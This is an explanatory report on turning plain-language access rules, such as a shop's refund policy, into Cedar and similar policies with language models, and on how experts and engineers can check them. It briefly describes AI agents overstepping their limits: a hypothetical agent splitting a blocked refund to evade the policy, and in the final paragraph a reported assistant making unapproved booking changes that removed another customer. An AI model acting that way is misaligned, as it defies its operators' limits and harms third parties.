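Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, applied a stricter standard to 372 ACRE statements that named a subject, an action and a resource. They counted a policy as correct only if it compiled, followed style rules, and passed both an allow test and a refusal test. Their newer system splits each statement into its parts before writing code and has up to three rounds to fix errors. It produced correct policies for 50.3% of the statements, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt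 to the same model.

Much of this gap arises because the single prompt produced code for only 77 statements. It got 74.0% of those right, while the full system got 90.9% of the statements it accepted right. But the full system was right for only 50% of all statements, because it rejected 166 as incomplete even though the dataset's labels supplied all three parts. Rejecting an unclear statement is often better than guessing, but the manager who wrote it still has no rule.

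Neither score shows that the policies match the original sentences, because the tests depend on the system's interpretation of those sentences. If the system misses the words "for their own team", the policy and the tests can both leave out that restriction.

In the newer system, software adjusts the tests to fit the code. If the code has a condition that an allow test doesn't mention, the software adds the missing detail to the test. Suppose the shop's rule wrongly required a supervisor's approval for every refund. A test with a $200 refund on a recent order should expose the mistake, but the software could add an approval to the test, which would then pass. The researchers acknowledge that they measured whether the policies work, not whether they fully match the author's intent, and they plan to generate tests independently.

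### Loose descriptions and complete ones

The wording of the input can matter as much as the system. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) gave GPT-4 three kinds of input and asked for policies in AWS's older access language.

In one test, GPT-4 wrote policies from lists of 35 to 180 specific requests to allow or refuse. Its policies decided 83.8% of the requests correctly on average, but it had more trouble with long and varied lists. In another test, GPT-4 worked from a software engineer's loose descriptions of 47 existing policies, most of them from online forums. Its policy usually allowed some requests that the original refused and refused some that the original allowed. The researchers found GPT-4's policies too broad and blamed the imprecise descriptions. When the engineer wrote the same requirements in a fixed format,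 such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, most of GPT-4's policies were more precise.

The fixed format helps because the engineer has already done the hardest part, which is deciding exactly who may do what. A compliance officer could probably learn the format, but would still have to make those decisions.

The highest scores come from a test in which the models wrote their own descriptions. Vatsa and colleagues had each model explain AWS policies in English and then, in a fresh session, rebuild each policy from its explanation alone. A solver checked whether the original and rebuilt policies allowed exactly the same requests. They did in 86.4% to 93.7% of cases for most of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One reasoning model scored 36.0%, and the non-reasoning models scored 15.4% to 45.8%.

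A model's explanation of a policy can list every name and condition in it, so rebuilding the policy from that explanation is closer to copying than to interpreting a manager's sentence. The 587 policies were also mostly small variations on 41 originals. On the same policies, the reasoning models correctly predicted only 59.1% to 67.9% of allow-or-deny decisions, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models could apparently reproduce many policies without being able to work out what those policies would allow.

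The researchers see a paradox here, because ordinary software can compile a complete and unambiguous specification without a language model, while an ambiguous one has no correct answer to check the model against. This is too pessimistic, since a complete specification in English still needs translating, and whoever wrote an ambiguous one can settle the doubtful cases. But it does explain why a high score on complete descriptions is little evidence of how well a model handles incomplete ones.

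### Comparing the scores

| Study | Input | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 375 synthetic requirements, usually about one action with several conditions | Valid Cedar | 97.9% and 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same 375 | Every check passed | 33.6% and 30.7% |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, Prose2Policy | 389 accepted statements | Code compiles | 95.3% |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, newer system | 372 statements | Compiles, follows style rules, passes its own tests | 50.3% |
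| Vatsa and colleagues, GPT-4 | 100 lists of requests | Listed requests decided correctly | 83.8% |
| Vatsa and colleagues, GPT-4 | 47 loose descriptions | Equivalent to the original policy | Most were not |
| Vatsa and colleagues, rebuilt policies | 587 explanations by the same model | Equivalent to the original policy | 86.4% to 93.7% for most reasoning models |

The Zhou results are for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

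A score above 90% can therefore mean that the code compiles, or that a model rebuilt a policy from its own detailed notes. Neither result predicts how often a manager would get the right refund rule. The systems also use different policy languages and models, which affect the scores, so the table can't be used to rank them.

Synthetic text can be as hard as real text. The ACRE statements are natural but short, while Zhou and colleagues' tidy requirements combine restrictions with exceptions. The manager's refund sentence has both difficulties, informal wording and an exception to a restriction.

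When a correct policy exists, the best measure is equivalence, meaning that the generated policy makes the same decision as the correct one on every request. Comparing the text would be too strict, because correct policies can be worded differently. A full set of checks is a good substitute for a reference policy, provided the checks match what the author meant.

### Too much access or too little?

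Most of the measured errors granted too much access. In Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excess access and 20.3% of those for missing access. Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%. Training reduced excess access, but the smaller model still failed 25.3% of the excess-access checks.

Errors often come from dropped conditions. A model may turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, for example. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that code from a single prompt omitted the ownership condition in three of five statements with phrases such as "their own records". It also omitted the status in four of nine statements that mentioned one, such as "pending". Their newer system searches the original sentence for ownership and status words and sends the code back if the matching condition is missing. No such omissions remained in these few examples. A similar check at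 the shop could require any rule based on a sentence about supervisors to mention approval, but it wouldn't detect whether the approval also lifted the $500 limit.

Models can also match names too broadly. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a model might turn a requirement about storage for logs and backups into access to anything with "log" or "backup" in its name.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also count missing deny rules as a serious fault, and found them missing from five of the eight prohibitions that the single prompt translated. Such a policy still refuses the prohibited action, because it refuses everything by default. But if someone later adds a permit rule broad enough to cover the action, the policy will allow it.

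Translating a document sentence by sentence can also produce policies that permit too little. AWS shows six rules from an imaginary bank's compliance document, with the Dogwood policies that its tool produced from them. The policies permit refunds and transfers under certain conditions, but none permits the agent to verify a caller's identity. Every transfer requires that check, so if these six rules were the bank's whole policy, default deny would block the check and the agent could never make a transfer. The full document may well permit the check elsewhere, but documents for human staff often omit what everyone takes for granted, and a faithful translation omits it too.

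The bank's transfer rule could also become too loose. The tool turned the document's prohibition, "Do not initiate a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified", into a rule that permits transfers if the caller's identity has been verified. If a compliance officer later adds a rule that permits transfers under $100, the agent can make those transfers without verifying the caller.

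## How can an expert check that the enforced policy says what they meant?

Experts can check a policy most easily by judging concrete cases, such as whether the agent may issue an approved refund of $5,000, because they often can't read the formal rule. Software can analyse the rule but can't determine whether it matches what the expert meant. Several methods for helping experts make that comparison have done well in tests, but language models or the researchers themselves did most of the reviewing, and no test had compliance or operations staff check the rules for an AI agent.

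The shop's faulty refund policy shows how the methods differ. Its second permit rule allows any refund that a supervisor has approved, whatever the amount.

| Method | What the manager would see |
|---|---|
| Reading the formal rule | `when { context.input.supervisor_approved }` |
| Approving one condition at a time | "A supervisor has approved the refund", and which other conditions apply with it |
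| Back-translation, which turns the rule back into plain language | "The agent may issue a refund if a supervisor has approved it" |
| Judging a case | "A supervisor has approved a $5,000 refund on a 10-day-old order. May the agent issue it?" |
| Trial run | A log entry for such a refund, if one comes up |

### Can people without technical training read Cedar?

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* says compliance teams can "create, understand, and audit rules without specialized coding knowledge". In its post on choosing Cedar, AWS supports a similar claim with the rule on bulk discounts, but neither post reports a test of its claim. Cutler and colleagues, who designed Cedar, judged it at least as readable as two other policy languages, but they call this view subjective. No published study seems to have measured how well non-programmers understand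 Cedar.

The discount rule is a good test of the claim. In AWS's English version, platinum customers get a discount on orders of 50 items or more, with an exception for limited-edition and seasonal products. If a platinum customer orders 59 ordinary mugs and one limited-edition vase, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the mugs get the discount and the vase doesn't. But the exception in the Cedar rule uses `containsAny`, which is true if the order includes even one excluded product, so the Gateway refuses the discount for the whole order. The rule is so easy to read that the auditor may never think to ask how it treats mixed orders.

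The closest evidence comes from people with more technical training than domain experts. Vatsa and colleagues asked 41 software engineers and graduate students to review policies in AWS's older access language. One policy had several narrow statements and one broad statement that gave access to every storage folder. Another task showed two versions of a policy that looked different but allowed the same access. Participants worked first from the code and then from a summary of what the policy allowed.

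| Task | Correct from the code | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy opens | 61% | 100% |
| Name something it opens outside the reports folder | 71% | 85% |
| List what the new version adds (nothing) | 44% | 95% |
| List what the new version removes (nothing) | 39% | 93% |

Some of the improvement may come from practice, because everyone saw the code first. By the researchers' cautious estimate, practice could account for all of the gain in the second task and up to about half in the other three.

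The summaries came from their tool PolicySummarizer, which calculates an exact pattern for the resources a policy gives access to and has a language model shorten it. Software then measures how closely the short pattern matches the exact one, and uses the exact one if they differ too much. The check is needed because 27 of the model's 546 short patterns for AWS policies had almost nothing in common with the exact ones.

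A compliance officer would need a different kind of summary from PolicySummarizer's, which looks like `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)` and describes which files a policy allows access to, not conditions such as a refund limit. *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a format closer to everyday language, with displays that show how two versions of an "if this, then that" program differ.

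Cedar is probably easier to read than AWS's older language, and an expert may understand a single short rule well. But the worst mistakes often come from how rules combine. Both permit rules in the faulty refund policy look sensible on their own. AWS concedes in its post on Cedar that people don't easily detect logical errors.

### Approving one condition at a time

AutoCedar, another system from Vatsa and colleagues, has a reviewer approve the meaning of the requirements in small pieces before a language model writes the policy. The reviewer can be a person or another model. The process has four steps:

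1. **Schema.** The model proposes the vocabulary one item at a time, for example that every refund has an amount. The reviewer approves or rejects each item.
2. **Intent map.** The model records which requests each sentence of the document affects, and how the sentences combine. The reviewer approves the map or objects to parts of it.
3. **Conditions.** The model writes each condition as a tiny Cedar rule. Software rejects any condition that is always true, never true or able to cause an error. The reviewer then sees the condition in plain English beside its source sentence.
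4. **Policy.** Software calculates floors and ceilings from the approved pieces. The model writes a policy, and the solver checks it against them.

The second step deals with ambiguity. In the researchers' example, a musician shares an album with her band and writes, "The producer may also download any track." This could give the producer separate permission, or it could mean that a band member must also be the producer. The map makes the choice explicit by sorting conditions into branches, which are alternative ways to get permission, and restrictions, which apply to all of them:

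> allowed = every restriction **and** (all of branch 1 **or** all of branch 2 **or** …)

If the shop manager split the refund sentence into four, the correct map would look like this:

| Sentence | Place in the map |
|---|---|
| No refund may exceed $500 | Restriction on all refunds |
| The agent may refund orders up to 90 days old | Branch 1 |
| The agent may refund older orders if a supervisor has approved | Branch 2 |
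| Refuse all other refunds | Makes the list of branches complete |

If the model put the $500 limit in branch 1 only, the map would contain the same mistake as the faulty policy. Every condition would still match its sentence, so a manager who checked only the conditions would approve them all. AutoCedar would then calculate a floor that requires the policy to allow an approved $5,000 refund on an old order, so the solver would reject the correct policy. The manager therefore has to check the map at least as carefully as the conditions.

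The fourth sentence is easy to forget. If a document doesn't state whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to say so, once for each kind of request. It also records which approvals depend on which sentence. If the manager later finds a mistake in the approval condition, only that sentence goes back to the model, and the other approvals stand.

In a test, AutoCedar running on GPT-6 Luna produced a policy equivalent to the correct one for 89.0% of 200 written requirements. GPT-6 Luna did so for 66.0% when it wrote the policies directly. Both methods received the correct schema, so the test did not cover the first step. A language model had written the requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most company documents.

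A second test used real requirements documents for three systems. Each method had to build its own schema as well as its policy. The researchers took 316 access requests from existing annotations of the documents, worked out the right decision for each, and entered the requests by hand.

| Source of the requests | Requests | Correct, AutoCedar | Correct, direct generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 67 | 58 | 42 |
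| Conference management | 41 | 31 | 16 |
| Health records | 208 | 179 | 51 |
| Total | 316 | 268 (85%) | 109 (34%) |

Direct generation did badly on health records because its schema used broad actions and generic resources, which blurred the distinctions the rules depended on. AutoCedar's main weakness was that its schema could not express 46 of the 316 requests, but its policy decided all but two of the others correctly. The researchers attributed some of these gaps to unclear or inconsistent source documents.

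These results don't show how well a manager would do as the reviewer. In both tests a model approved the pieces, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with people doing so. People took part only in a separate study, in which 14 readers saw an access request and Cedar excerpts from two unnamed systems. They preferred AutoCedar's excerpt in 82 of 98 answers. The researchers don't report whether the readers could program, and the readers judged finished Cedar code, not the plain-English pieces that a manager would approve.

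### Turning the rule back into English

Back-translation starts with existing rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes NGAC-IR, a system built around this idea. It produces policies in a format from NIST, the US standards agency.

A language model fills in a form for each sentence of a document, recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource, and under what condition. Ordinary software turns the form into a policy and links every rule to its source sentence. It then writes each rule in English from a fixed template, and a separate call to a language model judges whether the source sentence states that rule. Five simpler checks look for typical misreadings, such as a sentence with "may" or "must" that produced no permission or duty. A person reviews anything these checks flag.

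The team had learned from an earlier system that a policy can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. To test that system, they planted 120 errors in correct policies by replacing a resource with a broader one. For example, they used "patient record" where the sentence gave access only to the patient's medical identifier. Five structural tests for problems such as duplicate or contradictory rules caught 11 of the errors (9.2%). Back-translation caught 109 (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 610 correct permissions.

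They then ran NGAC-IR on 714 sentences from public requirements documents. They counted 95.7% of its outputs as faithful to the sentence, including those with minor problems. The checks sent 75 sentences (10.5%) to review.

| Output | Sentences | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 31 | 26 |
| Minor problem | 133 | 24 |
| Correct | 550 | 25 |

The share with no problems was 77.0%. A company may care more about this stricter figure because a minor problem could be a name that was slightly too general, which in a permission policy can mean too much access.

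The checks were also weakest at catching dropped conditions, the kind of mistake in the refund policy. Only four of the 31 errors were of this kind, and the checks missed three of them. None of the planted errors was a dropped condition. A rule that has lost a condition still reads much like its source, just as "The agent may issue a refund if a supervisor has approved it" reads much like the manager's sentence. To catch the missing $500 limit, the judge would also have to check for parts of the sentence that appear in no rule. NGAC-IR could not store the limit in any case, because it has no field for quantities.

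Even a perfect back-translation can describe something other than the enforced policy. NIST's enforcement software can't check conditions, so the ordinary export granted 98 of 715 permissions even when their conditions weren't met. NGAC-IR generates its English from an earlier stage, where the conditions are still present, so a reviewer could approve "Students may register before the deadline" while the running system let them register after it. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions, so that the system refuses those requests until another program can check the condition. For the shop, the safest course is to generate the English from the Cedar rules that the Gateway uses.

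Habib and colleagues judged the outputs themselves, with help from a language model and without knowing which system had produced each one. They measured how many errors reached a reviewer but did not test how many of those the reviewer would recognise.

### The question that exposes the refund rule

A manager can also check a policy without reading any version of it. When two candidate policies disagree, a solver can find a request that they decide differently, and the manager only has to say which decision is right. For the correct refund policy and the faulty one, the question could be:

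> A supervisor has approved a $5,000 refund on a 10-day-old order. May the agent issue it?

"No" rules out the faulty policy, and "yes" rules out the other one. But the answer may depend on the amount. A manager who rejects $5,000 might accept $510 because supervisors can be trusted with small exceptions. In that case neither policy is right, so it would be worth asking about both amounts.

Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues developed this method for computer networks, as they describe in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025). A network device applies the first rule that matches, so the effect of a new rule depends on its place in the list. Their prototype, Clarify, finds an example for which two positions give different results, shows the user both, and inserts the rule accordingly. Each answer can eliminate half of the remaining positions. If a new rule overlaps with *k*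 existing ones, the number of questions is therefore at most:

> ⌈log₂(*k* + 1)⌉

Even 100 overlapping rules would need only seven questions. Such overlaps are common. On one university network, 37.7% of 11,088 access lists contained conflicting rules, or 18.6% excluding the simplest cases, such as a general rule with one exception. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI for running networks, also names overlapping rules and unclear priorities as the most common sources of ambiguity. It recommends asking a few specific questions and recording the answers before software generates any change.

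Mondal and colleagues call their work a toy demonstration. The prototype can place a new rule only at the top or bottom of a list. They tested it on a small invented network, where it asked 17 questions in total. No network operators took part, so we still don't know how reliably people answer such questions.

The solver would also need a second policy to compare, and the shop wouldn't have one if a language model produced only the faulty policy. Software could have several models translate the same sentence and compare the results, but it would find no differences if they all made the same mistake. Some ambiguities depend on facts that the policy doesn't contain.

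| What the manager's sentence leaves open | A question that settles it | Can a solver find it from the refund policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Does approval lift the $500 limit? | May the agent issue an approved $5,000 refund? | Yes |
| Do the 90 days run from order or delivery? | A customer ordered 95 days ago and received the goods 88 days ago. May the agent refund $200 without approval? | Only if the schema has both dates |
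| Is $500 the limit per refund or per customer? | The agent has already refunded this customer $400. May it refund another $400? | No, because Cedar sees one request at a time |

Language models can help invent test cases when there is only one policy. Monteiro and Das (2026), in *Sketch-Based Access Control*, tested this with 14 people, most of whom reported a basic familiarity with permission settings. The participants drew who should have access to devices in a home, office or lab they knew well. A model turned each drawing into rules and pointed out possible risks. It then split the rules into variable parts, such as person and time. An algorithm chose combinations near the limits, and the model turned them into short scenarios, such as a guest trying to use the front camera at 11 pm.

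Some scenarios showed participants cases they had missed. One participant had given access to "friends", saw a scenario about a friend of a friend, and narrowed the rule to a list of approved friends. Another added an exception after reading about a guest who needed the Wi-Fi one minute before the permitted time. Five people changed nothing at this stage, because the scenarios matched what they wanted.

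Participants rated how well their final policies matched their intent at 4.85 out of 5 on average. This is weak evidence, since almost all the students in the older Facebook study were also satisfied with settings that were wrong. Each scenario also came with the expected decision, which made it easy to agree without much thought. In a stricter test, the person would give their own answer before the same case was run through the real policy engine. Software should compare the two results, because people can miss a mismatch. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* often set rules that didn't fit the answers they had just given.

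### Trial runs that only write a log

AWS lets an administrator connect a set of policies to AgentCore's Gateway either to enforce decisions or only to log them. In log-only mode, the manager can see what the policy would have done with real requests before it affects any customers. This is a good way to find rules that refuse too much. If the policy would have blocked 40 ordinary refunds in its first week, the manager will probably recognise the mistake at once.

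Rules that allow too much are harder to find this way, because the log records a wrongly permitted refund as one more "allow" among thousands. The revealing case may also never come up. If a fraction *p* of refunds would expose a mistake, the chance that a trial with *n* refunds includes none of them is:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one refund in 2,000 is over $500 and has a supervisor's approval, a trial with 1,000 refunds would have a 61% chance of missing the fault. An attacker might also wait until after the trial to exploit it. The manager should therefore add invented cases, including the approved $5,000 refund, to the real ones and look at the largest refunds that the policy would have allowed.

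A log-only trial can't show how the agent would react to a refusal either. If the Gateway blocked a $1,200 refund, the agent might try three refunds of $400, but in log-only mode the $1,200 refund goes through. The shop also needs another limit during the trial, such as one in the payment system, because the new policy doesn't block anything yet.

### Careless approvals and missing cases

People can approve a condition or a back-translated sentence without reading it, as they do with an agent's requests when they get tired of them. AutoCedar makes each approval easier but requires many of them. The health records document in its test had 368 sentences about access, and a reviewer may have to approve a condition for every action that a sentence restricts. Vatsa and colleagues warn that if the reviewer approves a wrong condition, "the verifier will faithfully check the wrong boundary."

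With Habib and colleagues' approach, a reviewer has less to check. A third of the 75 flagged sentences had nothing wrong with them, but reading the other 639 would have revealed only five more errors. However, a reviewer who knows that the software has already checked the unflagged rules may read them less carefully.

To measure whether its reviewers are reading, a company could plant a few known mistakes among the conditions awaiting approval and count how many the reviewers reject. Habib and colleagues planted mistakes to test software. Asking reviewers about individual cases also helps if "no" is often the right answer, because someone who always clicks "yes" will soon contradict the written refund policy.

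Reading a policy carefully doesn't help with a case that nobody raises. Software can vary the facts that the policy already mentions, such as the amount, the order's age and the approval, but it might miss one that the policy leaves out, such as whether the goods were faulty. People also find it difficult to think of missing cases. In an earlier study by Monteiro and Das, 14 participants set rules for a simulated smart office, and one said that who should see which data "isn't really a thing I commonly think about". Cards that described what each device could do and how someone might misuse it helped participants notice risks they had overlooked, such as what a thermostat can reveal about people.

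The shop's best source of such prompts is probably its own records of complaints and unusual refunds. Those records would include a parcel that took four months to arrive, but software that had only the order date would treat a refund for that parcel as an ordinary late refund.

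## How can the work be divided between domain experts and engineers?

Domain experts and engineers should agree on the schema, because it determines which rules anyone can write. An expert can then be responsible for the rules while an engineer checks how they combine. This advice rests on interviews, small trials and reasoning, since nobody seems to have compared the arrangements in one experiment.

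| Arrangement | What the expert decides | What the engineer decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer writes after an interview | The goal, as far as the interview covers it | Everything the interview left open | The engineer may settle business questions without noticing |
| Expert fills in an approved template | The values, such as $500 and 90 days | Which conditions exist and how they combine | The template may have no place for an important case |
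| Both write side by side | What each sentence means | How to express it | It takes hours of both people's time |
| Expert writes, engineer reviews | The whole rule | Whether the rule is safe to use | The engineer can't tell whether 90 days is the right limit |

### What gets lost in a handover

French government agencies have long used the first arrangement, in which lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the law itself. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, interviewed lawyers and programmers at one agency and found that the specification was often ambiguous or incomplete, so programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what they meant. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but tight budgets limited the number and quality of the tests.

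A phone call helps only if the programmer notices that there is something to ask. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a study of French housing benefits, identified three types of small choice that programmers make without anyone noticing. The researchers had no access to the official program, so they rebuilt the calculation and met the officials who write the housing rules. An engineer at the shop would make such a choice by counting the 90 days from the order date because that date happened to be in the database.

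After a handover, experts may also be unable to see what the system enforces. In *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access to buildings or files at two universities and three non-profit organisations. The people who decided the policy were often not the ones who put it into the system. The deciders usually couldn't view or change the enforced policy, and the implementers often didn't know when a change was needed. Six of the implementers described staff changes that nobody had told them about.

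Sending the experts a copy of the policy didn't solve this. Two administrators regularly received lists of who could open their department's doors, but they checked the lists only once or twice a year, and sometimes found people who shouldn't have had access. The interviews were mostly about doors and included no for-profit companies, but experts could easily neglect a refund policy in the same way.

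### Writing side by side

Catala is a programming language for law that places each passage of a statute next to the code that implements it. Its designers want a lawyer and a programmer to work through the text together. The programmer writes the code, and the lawyer watches and reviews it. According to Catala's manual, the programmer is responsible for explaining the language to the lawyers.

This forces both people to settle details that a reader can skip. Communications of the ACM describes how Jonathan Protzenko, one of Catala's creators, and the law professor Sarah Lawsky spent hours debating one fine point. Lawsky taught the text every year and was surprised to find she didn't know it as well as she had thought.

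Reviewing finished code is less reliable. Merigoux and colleagues deliberately replaced a "≤" with a "≥" in the Catala code for part of an American tax law, then gave the code to 18 law students with no programming experience. The students read it for 10 minutes and then questioned Catala's creators for 15. Seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but only two of the seven had spotted the error.

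Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but the other five students were ready to certify code that reversed a condition. The students were French and didn't know the American law, so a compliance officer reading familiar rules might do better. Still, AWS's product guide describes developers writing most policies and compliance teams auditing them, which relies on auditors noticing the kind of error that five of the seven students missed. A test case would help more, because if someone reversed the comparison in the shop's $500 limit, a test with a $50 refund would fail.

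Several experts can also draft a policy together. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) observed 19 workshops in which nine mental-health experts helped write rules for how OpenAI's models should answer questions about mental health. The experts had no model that followed their draft, so they couldn't see what effect their rules had. They also spent a lot of time on exact wording. They made more useful suggestions when they had example conversations to discuss.

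The researchers then built PolicyPad, a shared editor with example conversations and a model that follows the current draft. They tested it with 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, who worked in eight groups. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler editor that had the same model but no built-in examples.

| | PolicyPad | Simpler editor |
|---|---|---|
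| New policy statements | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all statements that were new | 51.9% | 18.2% |

A statement counted as new if it added something to a set of existing policies, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. One group of lawyers, for example, wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Experts who rated another group's policies showed no significant preference for those written in PolicyPad.

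The study measured collaboration and novelty, not whether the rules were enforced correctly. The model received the policy as a prompt, so nothing forced it to comply. Participants rarely challenged each other, and they accepted every policy statement the software suggested. One said they liked the suggestions "even if they weren't necessarily dead on". Accepting suggestions this readily does little harm in brainstorming, but it could put a bad rule into a permission policy. To reduce this risk, each person at the shop could write down their own decision on a difficult refund before the group discusses it.

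### Letting experts edit and engineers approve

Bauer and colleagues suggest that the people who decide a policy should be able to change their own part of it directly. Implementers could preview and approve each change before it took effect. The shop's manager would then not have to explain every new limit to an engineer.

The suggestion draws partly on *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (2008), an earlier study by the same team. It compared the access to offices that people wanted to give with the access they gave. People gave less access with a flexible electronic system than with physical keys, and their policies matched their wishes better. Because the study compared two technologies, it doesn't show that experts write better rules than engineers would with the same system.

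An engineer who approves the rules can also catch only some of the mistakes in them. The engineer can see that a second permit rule bypasses the $500 cap, but if the manager typed 90 days and meant 60, only the manager can catch it.

### Who should own the schema, rules, exceptions and tests

Whoever owns a part of the policy has the final say on it and is responsible for mistakes in it. The following split gives each decision to the person more likely to know the answer.

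| Part | Owner | What the other person does |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Engineer | The expert lists the facts that decisions depend on and approves each definition |
| Rules | Expert | The engineer checks how they combine |
| Exceptions | Expert | The engineer gives each one an end date and checks that it lifts only the intended limit |
| Tests | Expert, for the right answers | The engineer adds cases such as missing inputs and simultaneous requests |

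The schema matters most because an expert can't state a condition that the schema doesn't include. If the refund tool has no input for faulty goods, the manager can't permit late refunds for them, however good the template or the reviewer is. Bauer and colleagues found the same problem in older systems, where people used awkward workarounds because the technology couldn't enforce the policy they wanted.

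The first meeting should therefore be about the facts that refund decisions depend on. The manager could bring 20 recent refunds, including some that staff argued about, and list everything that affected each decision. The engineer would then find a trustworthy source for each fact or explain that there isn't one. Next, a reviewer could approve the schema item by item, as in AutoCedar.

Each item also needs a definition that both people understand. Suppose `order_age_days` counts from the order date, and an engineer later changes it to count from delivery. The text of the rules stays the same, so software that compares the old and new policies will report them as equivalent. But a customer who ordered 95 days ago and received the goods 88 days ago can now get a refund without a supervisor's approval. The manager should approve such changes. Tests can also catch them, but only if the tests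 start from a complete order record instead of an already calculated number of days.

Exceptions cause trouble because people forget them. Four of the implementers in the 2009 interviews tried to ban exceptions. One kept them out of his electronic system by giving the security guards a list of people they could let into particular rooms. The shop could similarly have a supervisor issue unusual refunds by hand, which would keep the agent's policy short. If the same exception comes up every week, the manager should probably turn it into a rule.

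### Emergency overrides

Some exceptions to access rules can't wait for a meeting. One person Bauer and colleagues interviewed ran a laboratory full of expensive equipment and normally let only a few staff in. In a fire, he would have trusted many more people to go in and switch things off. He wanted to give them access that worked only in emergencies and alerted him at once, but he had no system that could do this.

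Another interviewee put keypads on all his laboratory doors, partly because people kept calling him at night when they couldn't get in. He read them a code over the phone and changed it the next day. He said he had given the code to "a lot of maintenance people and security people", so the override had become an ordinary way to open the door.

The same thing has happened in hospitals, where a refusal can endanger a patient. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg's *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006) examined a patient record system that let staff exceed their normal permissions when necessary. Staff did this so often and so widely that it could no longer be considered an exception.

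A shop can be stricter than a hospital, because most refunds can wait until Monday. But if a kettle turned out to be a fire risk on a Saturday night, the manager might want the agent to refund every buyer immediately, including those with old orders. An override for this could cover only that kettle, keep the $500 cap, alert the manager and end after 48 hours.

The engineer has to prepare such an override in advance. Because forbid rules override permit rules, the exception has to go into any forbid rule for old orders, not into a new permit rule. The emergency signal must come from a person through a system that the agent can't control. If it were an ordinary tool input, the model could set it itself.

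Someone should count how often staff use the override. Frequent use suggests that the normal rules are missing a case, or that people have found a convenient way around them.

### Changing a rule and answering for it

Permissions that were right when granted can become dangerous later. Bauer and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale, which reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. An employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them, and nobody had removed his old access. He used it, along with what he had learned in his previous job, to trade far beyond the bank's limits.

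It also helps if only one group can change each rule. The manager of one university's swipe-card system refused to let two departments share control of a door. Other implementers disliked shared control because they might get the blame for somebody else's change.

Suppose the shop's manager wants to raise the refund limit from $500 to $600. A careful change could go like this:

1. The manager enters the new limit and records the reason for it.
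2. Software runs the agreed tests and reports that the new policy is more permissive.
3. The engineer checks the other rules and notices the daily cap of $1,000. Two refunds at the old limit fitted under it, but two at the new limit would not.
4. The manager decides whether to raise the daily cap as well.
5. A second person approves the change, and the engineer keeps the old version ready in case the shop needs to restore it.

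*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Organisations should log changes to permissions and audit them regularly, and agents must not be able to change their own permissions.

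The guidance also describes an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's identity.

Other official guidance also calls for clear responsibility. Australia's National AI Centre advises businesses to name a senior leader for AI as a whole and a specific person for every AI system, according to Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents*. If vendors, developers and integrators are all involved, the business should make clear who is responsible for each part. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia explains that Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* calls for responsibilities to be clearly allocated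 both inside and outside the organisation.

This advice leaves open whether a compliance officer or an engineer should write a particular rule. Making one person accountable for each agent is also too coarse for a refund policy. The shop could make the manager responsible for the 90-day limit and the engineer responsible for supplying the correct order date. If a late refund went through, the shop would then know whom to ask first.

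### Which rules are worth the time?

Joint work is slow. Catala's creators and a group of tax lawyers needed four two-hour sessions to code about 15% of one section of American tax law. At that pace, the whole section would take more than 50 hours of meetings, although they expect the rest to be easier. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* still describes translating law into Catala by hand as labour-intensive. Feng and colleagues also say that their 90-minute sessions took a lot of time and resources and could easily have run longer.

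People usually reply that only high-consequence rules need this much attention. A refund policy is also far shorter than a tax code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them. By that standard, a payment to a new bank account is worth a meeting, but a $20 refund to the customer's original card needs little discussion.

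Small sums of money can be a poor guide, though. Dynamic Business reports that an AI assistant in Australia made unapproved changes to a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. A gym class is a minor matter, but the removal couldn't be undone and affected someone who had never used the assistant.

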